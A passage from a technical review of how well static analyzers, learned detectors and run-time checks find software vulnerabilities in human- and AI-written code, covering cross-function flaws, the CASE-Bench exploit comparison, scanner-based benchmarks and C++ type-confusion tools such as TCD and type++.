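But a fix shows only where the programmer chose to change the code. In the message program, a programmer could repair the type confusion entirely inside `render`, by switching to `dynamic_cast` and returning early if the result is null. The flaw would still span functions, because the text message comes from `read_packet`, two calls away. After selecting the one-function fixes, Sun and colleagues separately checked that the repository contained the information needed to find and repair each flaw, rather than assuming the function's own code was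 enough.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, describe a bug in the Linux driver that shares USB devices over a network. Its function `put_busid_priv` releases a lock belonging to a record that the caller passes in. On some error paths there is no such record, so the caller passes a null pointer and the kernel crashes. The fix adds a null check to `put_busid_priv`. Someone reading only the original function would see no sign that the pointer could be null.

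### The distance from repair to crash: InterPVD

*On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring how far a flaw travels. It defines a vulnerability as *inter-procedural* if the statement that triggers the fault depends on the statement that needs repair, and the two are in different functions. Its dataset, InterPVD, contains 769 known vulnerabilities from 53 C and C++ products. A tool proposed the triggering statements, and at least two researchers checked each case.

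By this definition, 24.3% of the vulnerabilities are inter-procedural. From repair to fault, they involve 2.8 functions on average.

In most of them (18.1% of the whole dataset), the function that needs repair calls the one that fails, directly or through others. For example, in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, `ieee802_15_4_if_print` passed on an address that was two bytes too far along. The function it called passed the address to a third, which read out of bounds. The fix removed the `+ 2` from the first function.

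In the remaining 6.2%, the fault occurs after the function that needs repair has returned. In Linux's ext4 file system, for example, `ext4_fill_super` calls `ext4_check_descriptors` to check data from the disk. The check let bad data through, and `ext4_fill_super` then wrote outside an array.

The InterPVD team also tested the shortcut of calling a flaw inter-procedural whenever its fix changes several functions. The shortcut missed 90.9% of the inter-procedural vulnerabilities because their fixes changed only one function. Only 7.8% of the flaws it labeled inter-procedural actually were. Many of the 804 CyberGym flaws fixed in one function could therefore have their cause and effect in different functions.

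Even 24.3% is a minimum for cross-function flaws. If the programmer repairs the cast in `render`, the repair and the fault are both in `render`, so InterPVD's definition would place the flaw inside one function. It would do the same for the flaw in the Linux USB driver, where the missing check and the bad lock release are both in `put_busid_priv`.

### Detectors that see one function at a time

The InterPVD team then tested five machine-learning detectors that classify one function at a time as vulnerable or harmless. They tuned each detector to miss 20% of the vulnerable functions overall and compared the detectors by F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

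When the detectors looked for the function that needed repair, F1 averaged 54.1% on inter-procedural vulnerabilities and 60.3% on those within one function. When they looked for the function where the fault occurs, the averages were 31.8% and 42.7%. The team concludes that inter-procedural vulnerabilities are harder for such detectors to find.

The detectors could barely tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones in either set, so that comparison doesn't mean much. In the first test, they flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions and 76% of the harmless ones on the inter-procedural set, and 81% of both on the other set. Many of the harmless functions were repaired copies of the vulnerable ones and differed from them by a few lines.

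F1 also depends on the share of test functions that are vulnerable. The reported rates imply that this share is about 41% in the inter-procedural set and 48% in the other. A program that flagged every function would have an F1 of about 58% on the first set and 65% on the second, higher than any of the five detectors on either set and with a similar drop between them. The six-point drop may therefore come from this difference between the test sets rather than from cross-function flaws being harder to spot.

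Giving a detector facts from other functions has not worked well on its own. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li and colleagues gave the UniXcoder model the code of each function's callers and callees (the functions it calls), along with the global variables it uses. Its accuracy on one balanced dataset fell from 56.7% to 54.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. Their own system, which selects the relevant context and trains a model to reason about it, reached 67.8% on the same dataset. Part of the problem is finding the useful facts among a lot of irrelevant code.

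Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, report similarly disappointing results for four commercial language models. Adding callees cut the share of vulnerable functions that GPT-4.1 mini recognised from 73.8% to 54.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 98% with or without them. The test contained only vulnerable functions, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%, and the Haiku result does not prove that the function alone is enough.

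One of Lira and colleagues' own examples shows what is missing. In libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, a function that parses incoming data reports success on an empty packet and returns a null pointer. Its caller then uses the pointer without checking it. The bug comes from the combination, since the parser could be correct if its callers expected a null pointer, and the caller could be correct if success always meant a valid one.

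The extra code does help in some cases. *VULPO*, a 2025 paper on training models to use context, describes a Linux driver that uses the result of a memory-allocating helper without a null check. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently called such code safe when it was given only the driver function. When it was also given the helper's code, which shows that the helper can return null, it found the missing check.

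### How often one function is too little

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) asked how often a function's own code is enough to decide whether it is vulnerable. They drew 100 functions labelled as vulnerable from each of three datasets commonly used to train and test detectors. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions alongside their fixes and vulnerability reports. They found that only 151 of the 300 contained the flaw, and they needed information from outside the function to confirm each of those.

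For 73 of the 151 vulnerable functions, the missing fact was what another function does when the vulnerable one calls it. For 64, it was what a caller might pass in. The remaining 14 depended on type declarations, global definitions or the system the program runs on. The researchers could also invent a plausible context that would make the function vulnerable for 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure.

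On at least two of these datasets, a detector can raise its score by spotting words that happen to correlate with the label, so high scores on them are weaker evidence that function-level detectors work than they had seemed. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on one dataset, where the best published detector reached 96%, and 62% on another, where the best reached 68%. On the third, it reached only 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector.

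The figure of 151 out of 151 depends on a strict question, whether the function alone shows that the flaw is real. In one example from Risse and colleagues, a function in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by a parameter called `num_splits` without checking that it isn't zero. They count the flaw as dependent on context because every caller might already rule out zero. A reviewer who saw only this function could reasonably ask for a check but could not know whether the crash can happen. Creed, the auditing tool in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), examines one function at a time, so it reports each finding with the condition under which it would be real.

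A looser test gives a lower share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its confirmed defect, and asked whether the code alone was enough for a verdict. The model judged that 99 of them (71.7%) needed evidence from elsewhere. In 60% of those 99 cases the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls, and in 19% it was in a check made by a caller. The rest needed earlier steps in the data's path, or type definitions and constants. The summaries probably made the task easier than real detection, where none are available, and the result depends on one model's judgement.

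In these two studies, a local view lacked the facts needed to confirm a known flaw in roughly 70% to 100% of cases. InterPVD's 24.3% is much lower because it counts only flaws whose fault and repair are in different functions. All three samples come from public records of vulnerabilities in existing projects, so these percentages apply to agent-written code only to the extent that agents make the same kinds of mistakes.

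## Static alarms compared with working exploits: CASE-Bench

RealSec-bench and the datasets of known vulnerabilities don't show how many of the flaws in a model's code a static analyzer would catch. Measuring that requires a way to find flaws without the analyzer, and *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used exploits. Six language models wrote 49,590 pieces of code for real projects. The team ran exploits against every piece that worked and also scanned it with CodeQL and Joern. The two analyzers flagged 60% of the code that the exploits broke.

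### How a task works

CASE-Bench has 145 tasks based on 144 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, across seven programming languages. Of the tasks, 65 involve memory safety, 42 involve injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's input as part of a command or query, and 25 involve failures of access control.

To make a task, an expert took the project as it stood just before the fix and cut out the lines that the fix changed, a median of ten. The model receives the file with the gap and a description of what the missing code should do, which doesn't mention attacks or defences. Its code has to build and pass functional tests before the team runs the exploit. The exploit succeeds if it has an effect the team defined in advance, such as triggering a report from a memory checker or letting a user act without permission.

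One task comes from the GIF reader of libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The old reader divided by zero when an image had a width of zero. The task description asks for code that reads the dimensions but doesn't mention that they may be zero. The project's other image readers check for this and reject such images. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 four different selections of code from the repository, none of which included this check. Each time, the code it wrote passed all the tests but crashed on the exploit. When a fifth selection included the check from the Targa reader, GPT-5.4 copied it, and its code was secure in every run.

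To check whether the exploits wrongly reject secure code that differs from the historical fix, a reviewer who had not seen the fix wrote another secure solution for each task, and 143 of the 145 passed. The exploits can also miss vulnerable code, since an attacker might succeed with a different input. The team wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, and these broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted the original.

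CASE-Bench excludes vulnerabilities whose fix changed more than ten files, along with 21 whose vulnerable code did not form one coherent region, so it lacks the most scattered flaws.

### How much of the repository a secure solution needs

Two experts sorted the tasks into three levels, according to what the author of a secure solution has to know about the project.

- At *L1* (41 tasks), the general features of the language are enough.
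- At *L2* (67 tasks), the solution needs something that the project provides, such as its own function for copying data with a length check.
- At *L3* (37 tasks), it depends on a rule that holds only in this project.

Most memory-safety tasks are at L1 or L2, and almost all access-control tasks are at L3.

The levels describe the repair, so a cross-function flaw can be at any level. The type confusion in `render` would be at L1, since `dynamic_cast` is enough to repair it.

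One L3 task, from the medical records system OpenEMR, depends on a rule specific to the project. Any logged-in user could change a patient's record through one page. The permission that page should have required appears only in another file, which uses it to decide whether to show part of a different page. Given only the file to complete, the six models wrote no secure solution in 18 attempts. Given general security advice, they mostly checked that the user was logged in, which doesn't stop a logged-in attacker, or required administrator rights, which locked out the doctors. A scanner would have similar trouble, because it can look for a missing check but can't determine which permission a clinic requires.

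Yu and colleagues also varied which code from the repository the models saw. With the file alone, 12.6% of attempts were correct and secure. The rate rose to 24.8% when the models also saw code the experts had picked out for each task, which covered the relevant safeguards and the path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation. An automatic version, which used CodeQL and Joern to trace data up to two calls away from the gap and collect the checks along the path, reached 18.1%. Filling the prompt with about 118,000 tokens of the repository gave 12.1%, slightly worse than the file alone.

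| Level | Tasks | Gain from the automatic path (percentage points) | Gain from the experts' selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 41 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| L2 | 67 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| L3 | 37 | 7.4 | 17.0 |

Interprocedural analysis can therefore help before there is new code to scan, mainly where the secure solution depends on the project. Knowing the rule was still not enough in many cases. Even with the experts' selection, only 12 of the 18 attempts at the OpenEMR task were secure, and four of the other six checked the permission after the page had processed the request.

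Vulnerable examples in the prompt made the generated code less secure, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues on copied flaws. In 74 tasks, the repository has other code with the same weakness. Adding one such example to the code experts had selected for the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the safeguard. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

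### Where the scan and the exploit disagree

Of the 49,590 attempts, 28,984 passed the functional tests. For each of these, Yu and colleagues compared the exploit's result with the results from CodeQL and Joern.

| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzers raised an alarm | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| Analyzers raised no alarm | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| Total | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

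Measured against the working exploits, the analyzers had a precision of 0.87 (13,167 of 15,068 alarms were on exploitable code) and a recall of 0.60 (they flagged 13,167 of 21,945 exploitable pieces of code). The analyzer and exploit results differed for 10,679 pieces, or 36.8%.

The precision is high partly because about 76% of the working code was exploitable, so a tool that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.76. The analyzers flagged 60% of the exploitable code and 27% of the code that resisted exploitation. At those rates, in a project where one piece of code in ten was exploitable, about 20% of their alarms would be right. That is closer to the share of real flaws that reviewers found among Semgrep's warnings in SecureVibeBench.

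In this experiment, a clean scan was weak evidence that code was secure. Of the 13,916 pieces of code that raised no alarm, 63% were exploitable, compared with 76% of all the working code.

Some of the 1,901 alarms on code that resisted the exploit may have been correct, because the exploit tries only one attack. If the 7.3% rate from the exploit variants held for all the tasks, about 510 of the pieces of code that resisted the exploit would be exploitable. Even if the analyzers had flagged all of them, precision would rise only to about 0.91 and recall to 0.61.

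Yu and colleagues do not split these counts by kind of flaw, by level or by analyzer, so recall on memory-safety bugs or on flaws that cross functions could be well above or below 60%. The evidence is also less varied than the large totals suggest, because they come from 342 attempts at each of 145 tasks, and six projects supply 67 of those tasks.

### Why these conditions favour the analyzers

For each task, CASE-Bench ran only the CodeQL and Joern queries written for the weakness the task was known to contain, and ignored any alarm whose path did not pass through the new code. A developer who scans a new change has neither advantage. CodeQL's default suite runs hundreds of queries, and the developer has to sort through whatever they report. The suite may also lack a query for the weakness in the code, as it does for type confusion. With the default suite, both precision and recall would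 probably be lower than in CASE-Bench.

The same queries did better on the original code. They missed 17% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 40% of the models' exploitable code, and flagged 13% of the repaired versions. The mix of tasks may explain part of the gap, because tasks on which the models often wrote working code count for more in the 40% figure. Another likely reason is that models often write checks that look right but don't work.

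Yu and colleagues name off-by-one bounds checks as an example of what the analyzers missed. This function, written here as an illustration, looks up a colour in an image's palette:

```c
int colour_at(const int *palette, int count, int index) {
    if (index < 0 || index > count)   // should be index >= count
        return -1;
    return palette[index];
}
```

A palette of 256 colours has positions 0 to 255. An image that uses colour 256 passes the check, and the function reads one entry past the end of the array. Running the program on such an image under a memory checker exposes the flaw. But a query that treats any comparison with `count` as a safeguard stops tracking `index` at the `if` and raises no alarm. To find the mistake, the analysis would have to establish that `index` can equal `count` and that `count` is the exact size of the array. The function that allocates the palette sets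 that size, and it may be in another file.

In 10% of the exploitable code, the model called the project's own safeguard but the exploit still succeeded. Another 6% contained other failed defences, such as a partial fix or a defence against the wrong attack. Yu and colleagues assigned these labels automatically, and the labels agreed well, but not perfectly, with a manual check of 200 pieces of code.

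The method of judging also changed which approach looked best. Yu and colleagues ranked 13 ways of choosing code for the prompt, once by the analyzers' verdicts and once by the exploits, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. The method that traces data with CodeQL and Joern ranked first when judged by the exploits. The analyzers' verdicts were more favourable to methods whose code contained defensive patterns, whether or not those patterns stopped the attack.

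### A check in the new code and a bad value from elsewhere

In 51 of the tasks, the real fix also changed other files. CASE-Bench leaves those files vulnerable and lets the model edit only the gap. In these tasks, 14% of the working but exploitable code guarded its own region but used an unchecked value from another part of the project that still had the flaw.

Suppose `colour_at` were fixed to compare `index` with `count` correctly. If another file took `count` from the image's header without checking it against the allocated memory, a count that was too large could still cause an out-of-bounds read. A reviewer who saw only `colour_at` would miss this bug because the check there would be correct.

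This is the closest these studies come to counting cross-function flaws in model-written code. It covers only the 51 tasks, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many pieces of code are behind the percentage or how many of them the analyzers flagged. The models could have avoided most of these failures, since the reviewers' alternative solutions also changed only the gap. But to do so, a model has to know that it can't trust the value, and that information is in another file.

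Coding agents can open the other files, but this helped little. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-agent and Claude Code on the same tasks. The agents read an average of 127,000 to 204,000 tokens of each repository but found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. Only 9% of their searches were for a security concept, while 71% were for something related to the code's required function, such as a file format. Between 16% and 18% of their attempts were correct and secure, about the same as when the same model was given code chosen by the best automatic selection method.

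When agents found and used the safeguard, 34.5% of runs were secure, compared with 12.7% when they never came across it. The runs that used it may have been on easier tasks, so the safeguard may not explain the whole difference.

### Clean Python files that an exploit could break

Static scanners can miss flaws that don't cross functions. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python files from three security datasets with Bandit and Semgrep. Neither tool flagged anything in 654 of them. A language-model agent running on the small model GPT-5.4 nano then read those 654 files and listed possible weaknesses. A second agent, using the same model, wrote exploits for the weaknesses and ran the exploits in an isolated container.

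The first agent suspected 394 weaknesses in 235 files. The second confirmed 120 of them in 83 files (12.7% of the clean files). Adding 20 weaknesses with partial evidence brings the total to 95 files, or 14.5%.

More than half of the confirmed weaknesses are of kinds that a local check could in principle find. Twenty-seven are programs that an attacker can make use up memory or processing time (CWE-400). Another 29 use a predictable random-number generator where security requires an unpredictable one (CWE-338 and CWE-330), a mistake often visible on one line. Nine hash passwords with functions so fast that the passwords are too easy to guess (CWE-916). For some of these kinds, neither scanner reported anything in the whole collection, which suggests that the rules are missing. Bandit flagged other cases of CWE-400 and CWE-330, so it had rules for those kinds, but they did not match these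 cases.

Each sample is a stand-alone file, so none of these flaws can span multiple files. Turning on cross-file analysis would not have found any of them.

The share of clean files that are exploitable could be higher than 14.5%, because the second agent never tested the 419 files in which the first suspected nothing, and some of those may be vulnerable. It could also be lower, because the same model proposed and confirmed each weakness, and no human expert checked the verdicts. The second agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak randomness, but Pourleyli and colleagues point out that it often had to show only that the generator was not meant for cryptography.

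The result also provides little evidence about ordinary model-written code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a benchmark of risky scripts for testing code agents. Another 12 came from CyberNative, the dataset of vulnerable code from language models.

In CASE-Bench, 63% of the unflagged code was exploitable. That is much higher, but the two figures are not comparable, because every CASE-Bench task comes from a known vulnerability and has a working exploit, which the team ran on all the code that passed the tests.

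In the Python study, Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds to scan all 1,355 files. The extra testing by the two agents took almost 29 hours, or a little over two and a half minutes for each clean file, and used 96 million tokens.

### When the scanner is the judge

Many published figures on the security of AI-written code come from a scanner alone. The best known are from Veracode, which sells security scanners. For Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models completed 80 functions from comments that described what each should do, with no security instructions. The tasks covered four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Code passed if Veracode's static analyzer found no flaw of the relevant kind.

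On average, 55% of the code passed in that update. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gives an average of 56%, with GPT-5.5 highest at 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

These rates don't show how many flaws the scanner misses, because a missed flaw counts as a pass. The CASE-Bench table shows how large this effect can be. Judged by CodeQL and Joern alone, 48% of the working code (13,916 of 28,984) would have counted as secure, compared with 24% when judged by the exploits. Veracode's rates may not also be twice too high, because it uses a different scanner and tests different languages and kinds of flaw, with no C or C++ and no memory-safety bugs.

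RealSec-bench has the same limitation. Researchers accept it because scanners take little work to run. Yu and colleagues spent several hours rebuilding the old environment for a single vulnerability, while Veracode has run its 80 tasks on more than 100 models.

Judging code with a scanner alone can also make the code look worse than it is, because the scanner's false alarms count as flaws. Veracode's results depend heavily on two kinds of flaw that models rarely avoid. In the spring update, only 15% of the code passed the check for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code on a web page, and 13% passed for log injection, compared with 82% for SQL injection and 86% for weak cryptography.

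Veracode says the rates are low because models can't follow data across many lines or files. But each of its tasks asks for one function, so the test doesn't measure that ability directly. Some of the failures may be code that is safe in its setting, for example because the logging system removes line breaks, but nobody can tell how many without an exploit.

The October rise is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the pass rates for the four kinds of flaw average 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%. The spring figures have a similar gap, 49% against 55%, even though the design has the same number of tasks for each kind. The averages may cover different sets of models. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so newer models may account for part of the rise.

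Of the four kinds of flaw, only cross-site scripting improved noticeably between July and October, from 15% to 18%. Log injection rose from 12% to 12.6%. If each kind makes up a quarter of the tasks, a three-point gain on one raises the overall rate by less than one point.

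## Finding type confusion by working back from each cast: TCD

None of the studies so far measures how many type confusions an analyzer catches. The most direct evidence for C++ comes from *TCD* (2019), in which Zou, Sui and colleagues present a detector of the same name. They believed it was the first static tool for type confusion in C++. It uses demand-driven pointer analysis to find which objects could reach each risky cast in a program.

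### Which casts TCD examines

TCD first combines the whole program into a single file of LLVM intermediate representation (IR), the simplified code that the Clang compiler produces on its way from C++ to machine code. IR lacks some of the type information TCD needs. For example, a C++ program can create an object inside a block of memory it already holds, and the IR may then show only an array of bytes. Zou and colleagues changed the compiler to mark each such creation and each cast with the types involved.

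TCD selects the marked casts that convert to a class type with `static_cast` or with `reinterpret_cast`, which converts between unrelated pointer types without any check. It ignores `dynamic_cast`, which is checked at run time, and `const_cast`, which only changes whether code may modify an object. For each selected cast, TCD runs one query to find which objects the resulting pointer may refer to.

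### Following a pointer back to its object

A query moves backward along *value-flow edges*, which link each use of a value to the statements that may have set it. TCD gets these edges from SVF, an open-source pointer analysis for LLVM. The next step depends on the kind of statement the query reaches.

- At an assignment, `p = q`, the query continues from `q`, because `p` may refer to anything that `q` does.
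- At a field address, `p = &q->f`, it continues from `q` and adds the field's distance from the start of the object.
- At a read from memory, `p = *q`, it has to work out which memory `q` refers to, find the statements that may have written there, and continue from the values they wrote.
- At a call, it treats passing an argument or returning a result as an assignment.
- At an allocation, it stops and records the object and its type.

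Reads from memory are the hardest of these. If `read_packet` in the example program put each message in a queue and `route` took it out, the query would reach the read from the queue and then need a second pointer query, about the queue itself, before it could look for the code that put messages in. TCD also treats all elements of an array as one, so a query about a cast of any element returns every object in the array as a possible answer.

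An object's type usually comes from its declaration or from the `new` expression that creates it. The C function `malloc` returns memory without a type, so TCD infers one from how the code later uses that memory.

### Matching calls with returns

A function that several callers share can mix up their objects. In this fragment, the cast is correct:

```cpp
Message* pass(Message* m) { return m; }

void preview() {
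    Message* a = pass(new TextMessage());
    Message* b = pass(new ImageMessage());
    ImageMessage* image = static_cast<ImageMessage*>(b);
}
```

The query from the cast reaches `b`, which holds the result of the second call to `pass`. A context-sensitive analysis records that call as it enters `pass` from the end. When it reaches the parameter `m`, it goes back only to the argument of the second call and finds the image. Without that record, it would also go back to the first call, find the text message and raise a false alarm.

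A query that starts inside a function has no record of which call site it came through, so when it reaches a parameter it continues to every caller. TCD records at most three call sites, so in a longer chain of calls it can lose track of the caller it came from and mix in objects from other callers.

### Adding up the offsets

Knowing which object reaches a cast isn't always enough, because a C++ class can have two parents. Zou and colleagues use an example like this one:

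```cpp
struct A { virtual ~A() {} };   // 8 bytes, for the type label
struct B { int y; };
struct C : A, B { int z; };

B* p = new C;                   // adds 8 to the address
C* q = static_cast<C*>(p);      // subtracts 8: correct

B* r = new B;
C* s = static_cast<C*>(r);      // subtracts 8: type confusion
```

A `C` object starts with its `A` part, and its `B` part begins eight bytes in. The compiler therefore adds eight bytes to the address when it converts a `C` pointer to a `B` pointer, and subtracts eight when it converts back.

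TCD describes each object by the type of the whole allocation and an offset within it. For the correct cast, this pair goes from (C, 0) to (C, 8) and back to (C, 0). Offset 0 of a `C` object holds both a `C` and its `A` part, and TCD picks the largest type, `C`. For the bad cast, the pair goes from (B, 0) to (B, −8), an address in front of the object, and TCD uses the type of the allocated object, `B`. SVF assumes that offsets are never negative, so it can't get the types right in such cases without this addition.

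TCD then compares the type of each object the query returns with the target type of the cast. It raises an alarm if any object is incompatible and otherwise classes the cast as safe. By that definition, a cast also counts as safe if the query finds no objects.

### The cast in `render`

In the example program, TCD starts its query from `image` and follows the same path as the demand-driven walk described earlier, from `render` through `route` to `read_packet`. The offset stays at 0 because `ImageMessage` has only one parent. At `new TextMessage()`, TCD records one object, (TextMessage, 0). A `TextMessage` is not an `ImageMessage`, so TCD raises an alarm at the cast.

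If a second function sent images through `route`, TCD would find both types and still raise the alarm, whereas Pedersen's CodeQL rule would drop it. But TCD ignores the conditions on a path, so it would raise a false alarm if `route` checked each message and passed on only images.

### Five bugs in Qt

Zou and colleagues ran TCD on seven command-line tools from Qt, a widely used C++ toolkit for graphical programs. Together with the base library they share, the tools have 526,385 lines of code. The team inspected every alarm by hand.

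| Qt tool | Real alarms | False alarms | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| moc | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| qdbuscpp2xml | 4 | 2 | 68 |
| qdbusxml2cpp | 4 | 2 | 121 |
| qlalr | 7 | 4 | 81 |
| qmake | 6 | 1 | 57 |
| rcc | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| uic | 4 | 2 | 103 |
| All | 28 | 11 | 435 |

That is a precision of 72%, but the 28 real alarms come from only five bugs, all in the shared library. One bug, in a template for maps, causes 16 of the alarms because the compiler makes a separate copy of the function for each type of map. The paper doesn't report whether any of the false alarms also share a cause. If each of the 11 had a different cause, a developer who grouped the alarms by cause would find 5 real bugs among 16 groups.

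In the `QJsonValue::detach` bug, the cast is in `qjsonvalue.cpp`, and TCD traced its pointer to three `malloc` calls in two other files. Each call allocates space for a header, a `Base` object and some extra room. The program then treats the `Base` object as an `Object`, a class derived from `Base`.

Zou and colleagues traced all four new bugs to this pattern, in which programmers calculate by hand how much memory a derived class needs. Part of the danger they describe is that someone may later add a field to the derived class and forget to enlarge the block, and the program will then access memory outside it. They report no input that triggers a crash through any of the four bugs, and no response from Qt's developers.

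### What the evaluation leaves out

The paper doesn't give the number of casts TCD checked, so readers can't tell how often it raised an alarm or how long each cast took. It doesn't report memory use either, but Zou and colleagues ran TCD on a machine with 256 GB and expect it to need tens of gigabytes on large programs.

TCD's recall is unknown because nobody has a list of all the type confusions in Qt. The only baseline is an earlier result from HexType, which checks casts at run time and had found one of the five bugs. Zou and colleagues did not compare TCD with another static analyzer.

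TCD stops a query after 10,000 value-flow edges, but the paper doesn't report how many casts reached that limit or how TCD classed them. It also doesn't report how many calls through function pointers SVF could not resolve. If a missing edge keeps TCD from finding the only object of an incompatible type, TCD treats the cast as safe.

Custom allocators are a similar gap. TCD recognises `malloc`, the creation of objects inside existing memory, and `new` operators defined by a class. Large C++ programs often have other functions that allocate pieces of a larger memory block, and the paper doesn't explain how TCD assigns types to those pieces.

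Running TCD today would also require rebuilding part of it. According to *Type Deduction Analysis Reconstructing Transparent Pointer Types in LLVM IR* (2026), pointers in LLVM's IR have not carried the type of the object they point to since version 17, which keeps some older analyses on outdated versions of LLVM. The change would not affect TCD's own marks, but its type inference for `malloc` probably relies on the missing pointer types.

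### Checking casts while the program runs

The main alternative is to check each cast at run time, when the object is there to inspect. HexType is a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds checks to a program as the compiler builds it. It records the type of each object in a separate table when the program creates the object, and looks it up at each cast. There is no need to guess which path the program took, so false alarms are much rarer. (They can still occur, because HexType sometimes keeps an old entry after the program has reused the memory.)

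Checking casts at runtime slows the program. In *Don't Waste My Efforts* (2024), Zhai, Qian and colleagues measured HexType on Chromium with three browser benchmarks, and the scores fell by 10.2%, 17.9% and 65.8%. Their tool, T-PRUNIFY, uses static analysis to find casts that don't need the check.

T-PRUNIFY relies on the type labels that C++ programmers often write themselves. In the example program, `Message` could have a field `kind` that each constructor sets to a different value, and `render` could test it before the cast. T-PRUNIFY searches the source code for three forms of label: a field set in the constructor, a function that returns a different constant in each class, and yes-or-no functions such as `IsVideoElement()`. It then finds the `if` and `switch` statements that test these labels, follows the pointer from the test to the cast, and removes HexType's check if the object must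 have a compatible type on every path.

T-PRUNIFY proved 6,704 of Chromium's 49,364 downward casts safe, or 13.6%. Because those casts run often, removing their checks cut the number of checks at run time by 65% to 85%, and the losses in benchmark score shrank to 7.7%, 4.4% and 33.9%. A version of Clang with HexType's checks took 369 minutes to compile the Linux kernel, and 231 minutes after T-PRUNIFY had removed some of them. Even then, it was more than ten times slower than a compiler with no checks.

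T-PRUNIFY can prove a cast safe only if the proof lies within one function. If `route` tested `kind` and `render` only did the cast, T-PRUNIFY would keep the check. In a hand-checked sample of 54 safe casts, it failed to prove three of them safe for this reason. Zhai and colleagues also sampled 50 casts that it had declared safe and found no mistakes, though the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

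When T-PRUNIFY's analysis fails, the check stays in place and the program only runs a little slower. TCD has no such fallback, so a failed query can leave a bug undetected. HexType traces pointers from allocations to casts, much as TCD does, and uses the results to remove some checks. But Zhai and colleagues point out that imprecise pointer analysis leaves many unnecessary checks in place. HTADE, a tool covered in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025), also removes checks before casts it can identify as safe.

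### A type label in every object: type++

In *type++* (2025), Badoux, Toffalini and colleagues make the check itself faster. Their dialect of C++, also called type++, gives every class involved in a downward cast the type label that classes with virtual functions already have, so the program no longer has to search a separate table. In their measurements, a check took 0.66 nanoseconds, compared with 5.13 for HexType.

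They tested it on the C++ programs in two versions of SPEC CPU, a standard set of performance benchmarks. On average, the programs ran 1.19% slower in the 2006 version and 0.82% slower in the 2017 version. The largest slowdown was 4.58%, for the 3D graphics program Blender. The checks covered about 90 billion casts. To make the programs compile and run correctly, the team changed 314 of the programs' 2.04 million lines.

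type++ found 122 type confusions, 14 of them new. That number counts places in the code, and 109 of them are in POV-Ray, an image-rendering program that appears in both versions of the benchmark. POV-Ray's authors had written separate structures that begin with the same fields and cast between them as if one were the parent of the other. C++ gives no guarantee that this works, although it usually does. One of the cases in Xalan-C++, a program that transforms XML documents, is just as harmless in practice, since both classes start with the field that the code reads. The 122 are violations of the language's rules, and Badoux and colleagues don't claim that an attacker could exploit each one.

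Chromium took far more work. After about twelve person-months, the team had changed 229 lines and protected 3,030 of the 3,201 classes that take part in downward casts. The browser's benchmark score fell by 1.42%.

The extra label causes most of the difficulty because it makes objects larger, while C code and precompiled libraries that share those objects expect the old layout. Developers also have to list their custom allocators, or some objects end up without a label. Badoux and colleagues found 16 custom allocators in the SPEC programs. C code and code that a JavaScript engine generates while it runs remain unprotected.

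### Inputs never run and paths never resolved

A run-time check covers only what the program does in that run. Zou and colleagues illustrated this with a small program whose bad cast happens only if an eight-byte input equals one particular number. The fuzzer AFL, which runs a program repeatedly with varied inputs, made 431 million attempts in 24 hours without reaching the cast. In a second program, one object in an array of 65,536 had the wrong type, and AFL did not reach it in 72 hours. TCD's method flags both casts because it ignores the conditions. Zou and colleagues designed these programs to defeat a fuzzer, so the programs show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

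A test on real code suggests that the limit matters. Badoux and colleagues added their checks to 32 randomly chosen classes in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, and fuzzed it for 12 hours. The fuzzer reached 8% of the engine's branches, compared with 15% in a build without the checks, so at least 85% went unreached in both. The team attributes the difference to new type confusions that stopped the program early.

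If the checks stay in the released program, they also cover paths that testing missed. When an attacker reaches such a path, the check stops the program before it uses the object. But the developers learn of the bug only then, and the user loses whatever the program was doing. Static analysis can report the bug before release, when it is easier to fix, provided that the analysis can follow the path and someone can tell the real alarms from the false ones.

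The published rules imply the following results for four versions of the example program. In the second and third, another function also sends images through `route`.

| What reaches the cast in `render` | CodeQL's rule | TCD | type++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only text messages | Alarm | Alarm | Stops at the first text message |
| Text and images | No alarm | Alarm | Stops at the first text message |
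| Only images, because `route` checks | No alarm | False alarm | Runs normally |
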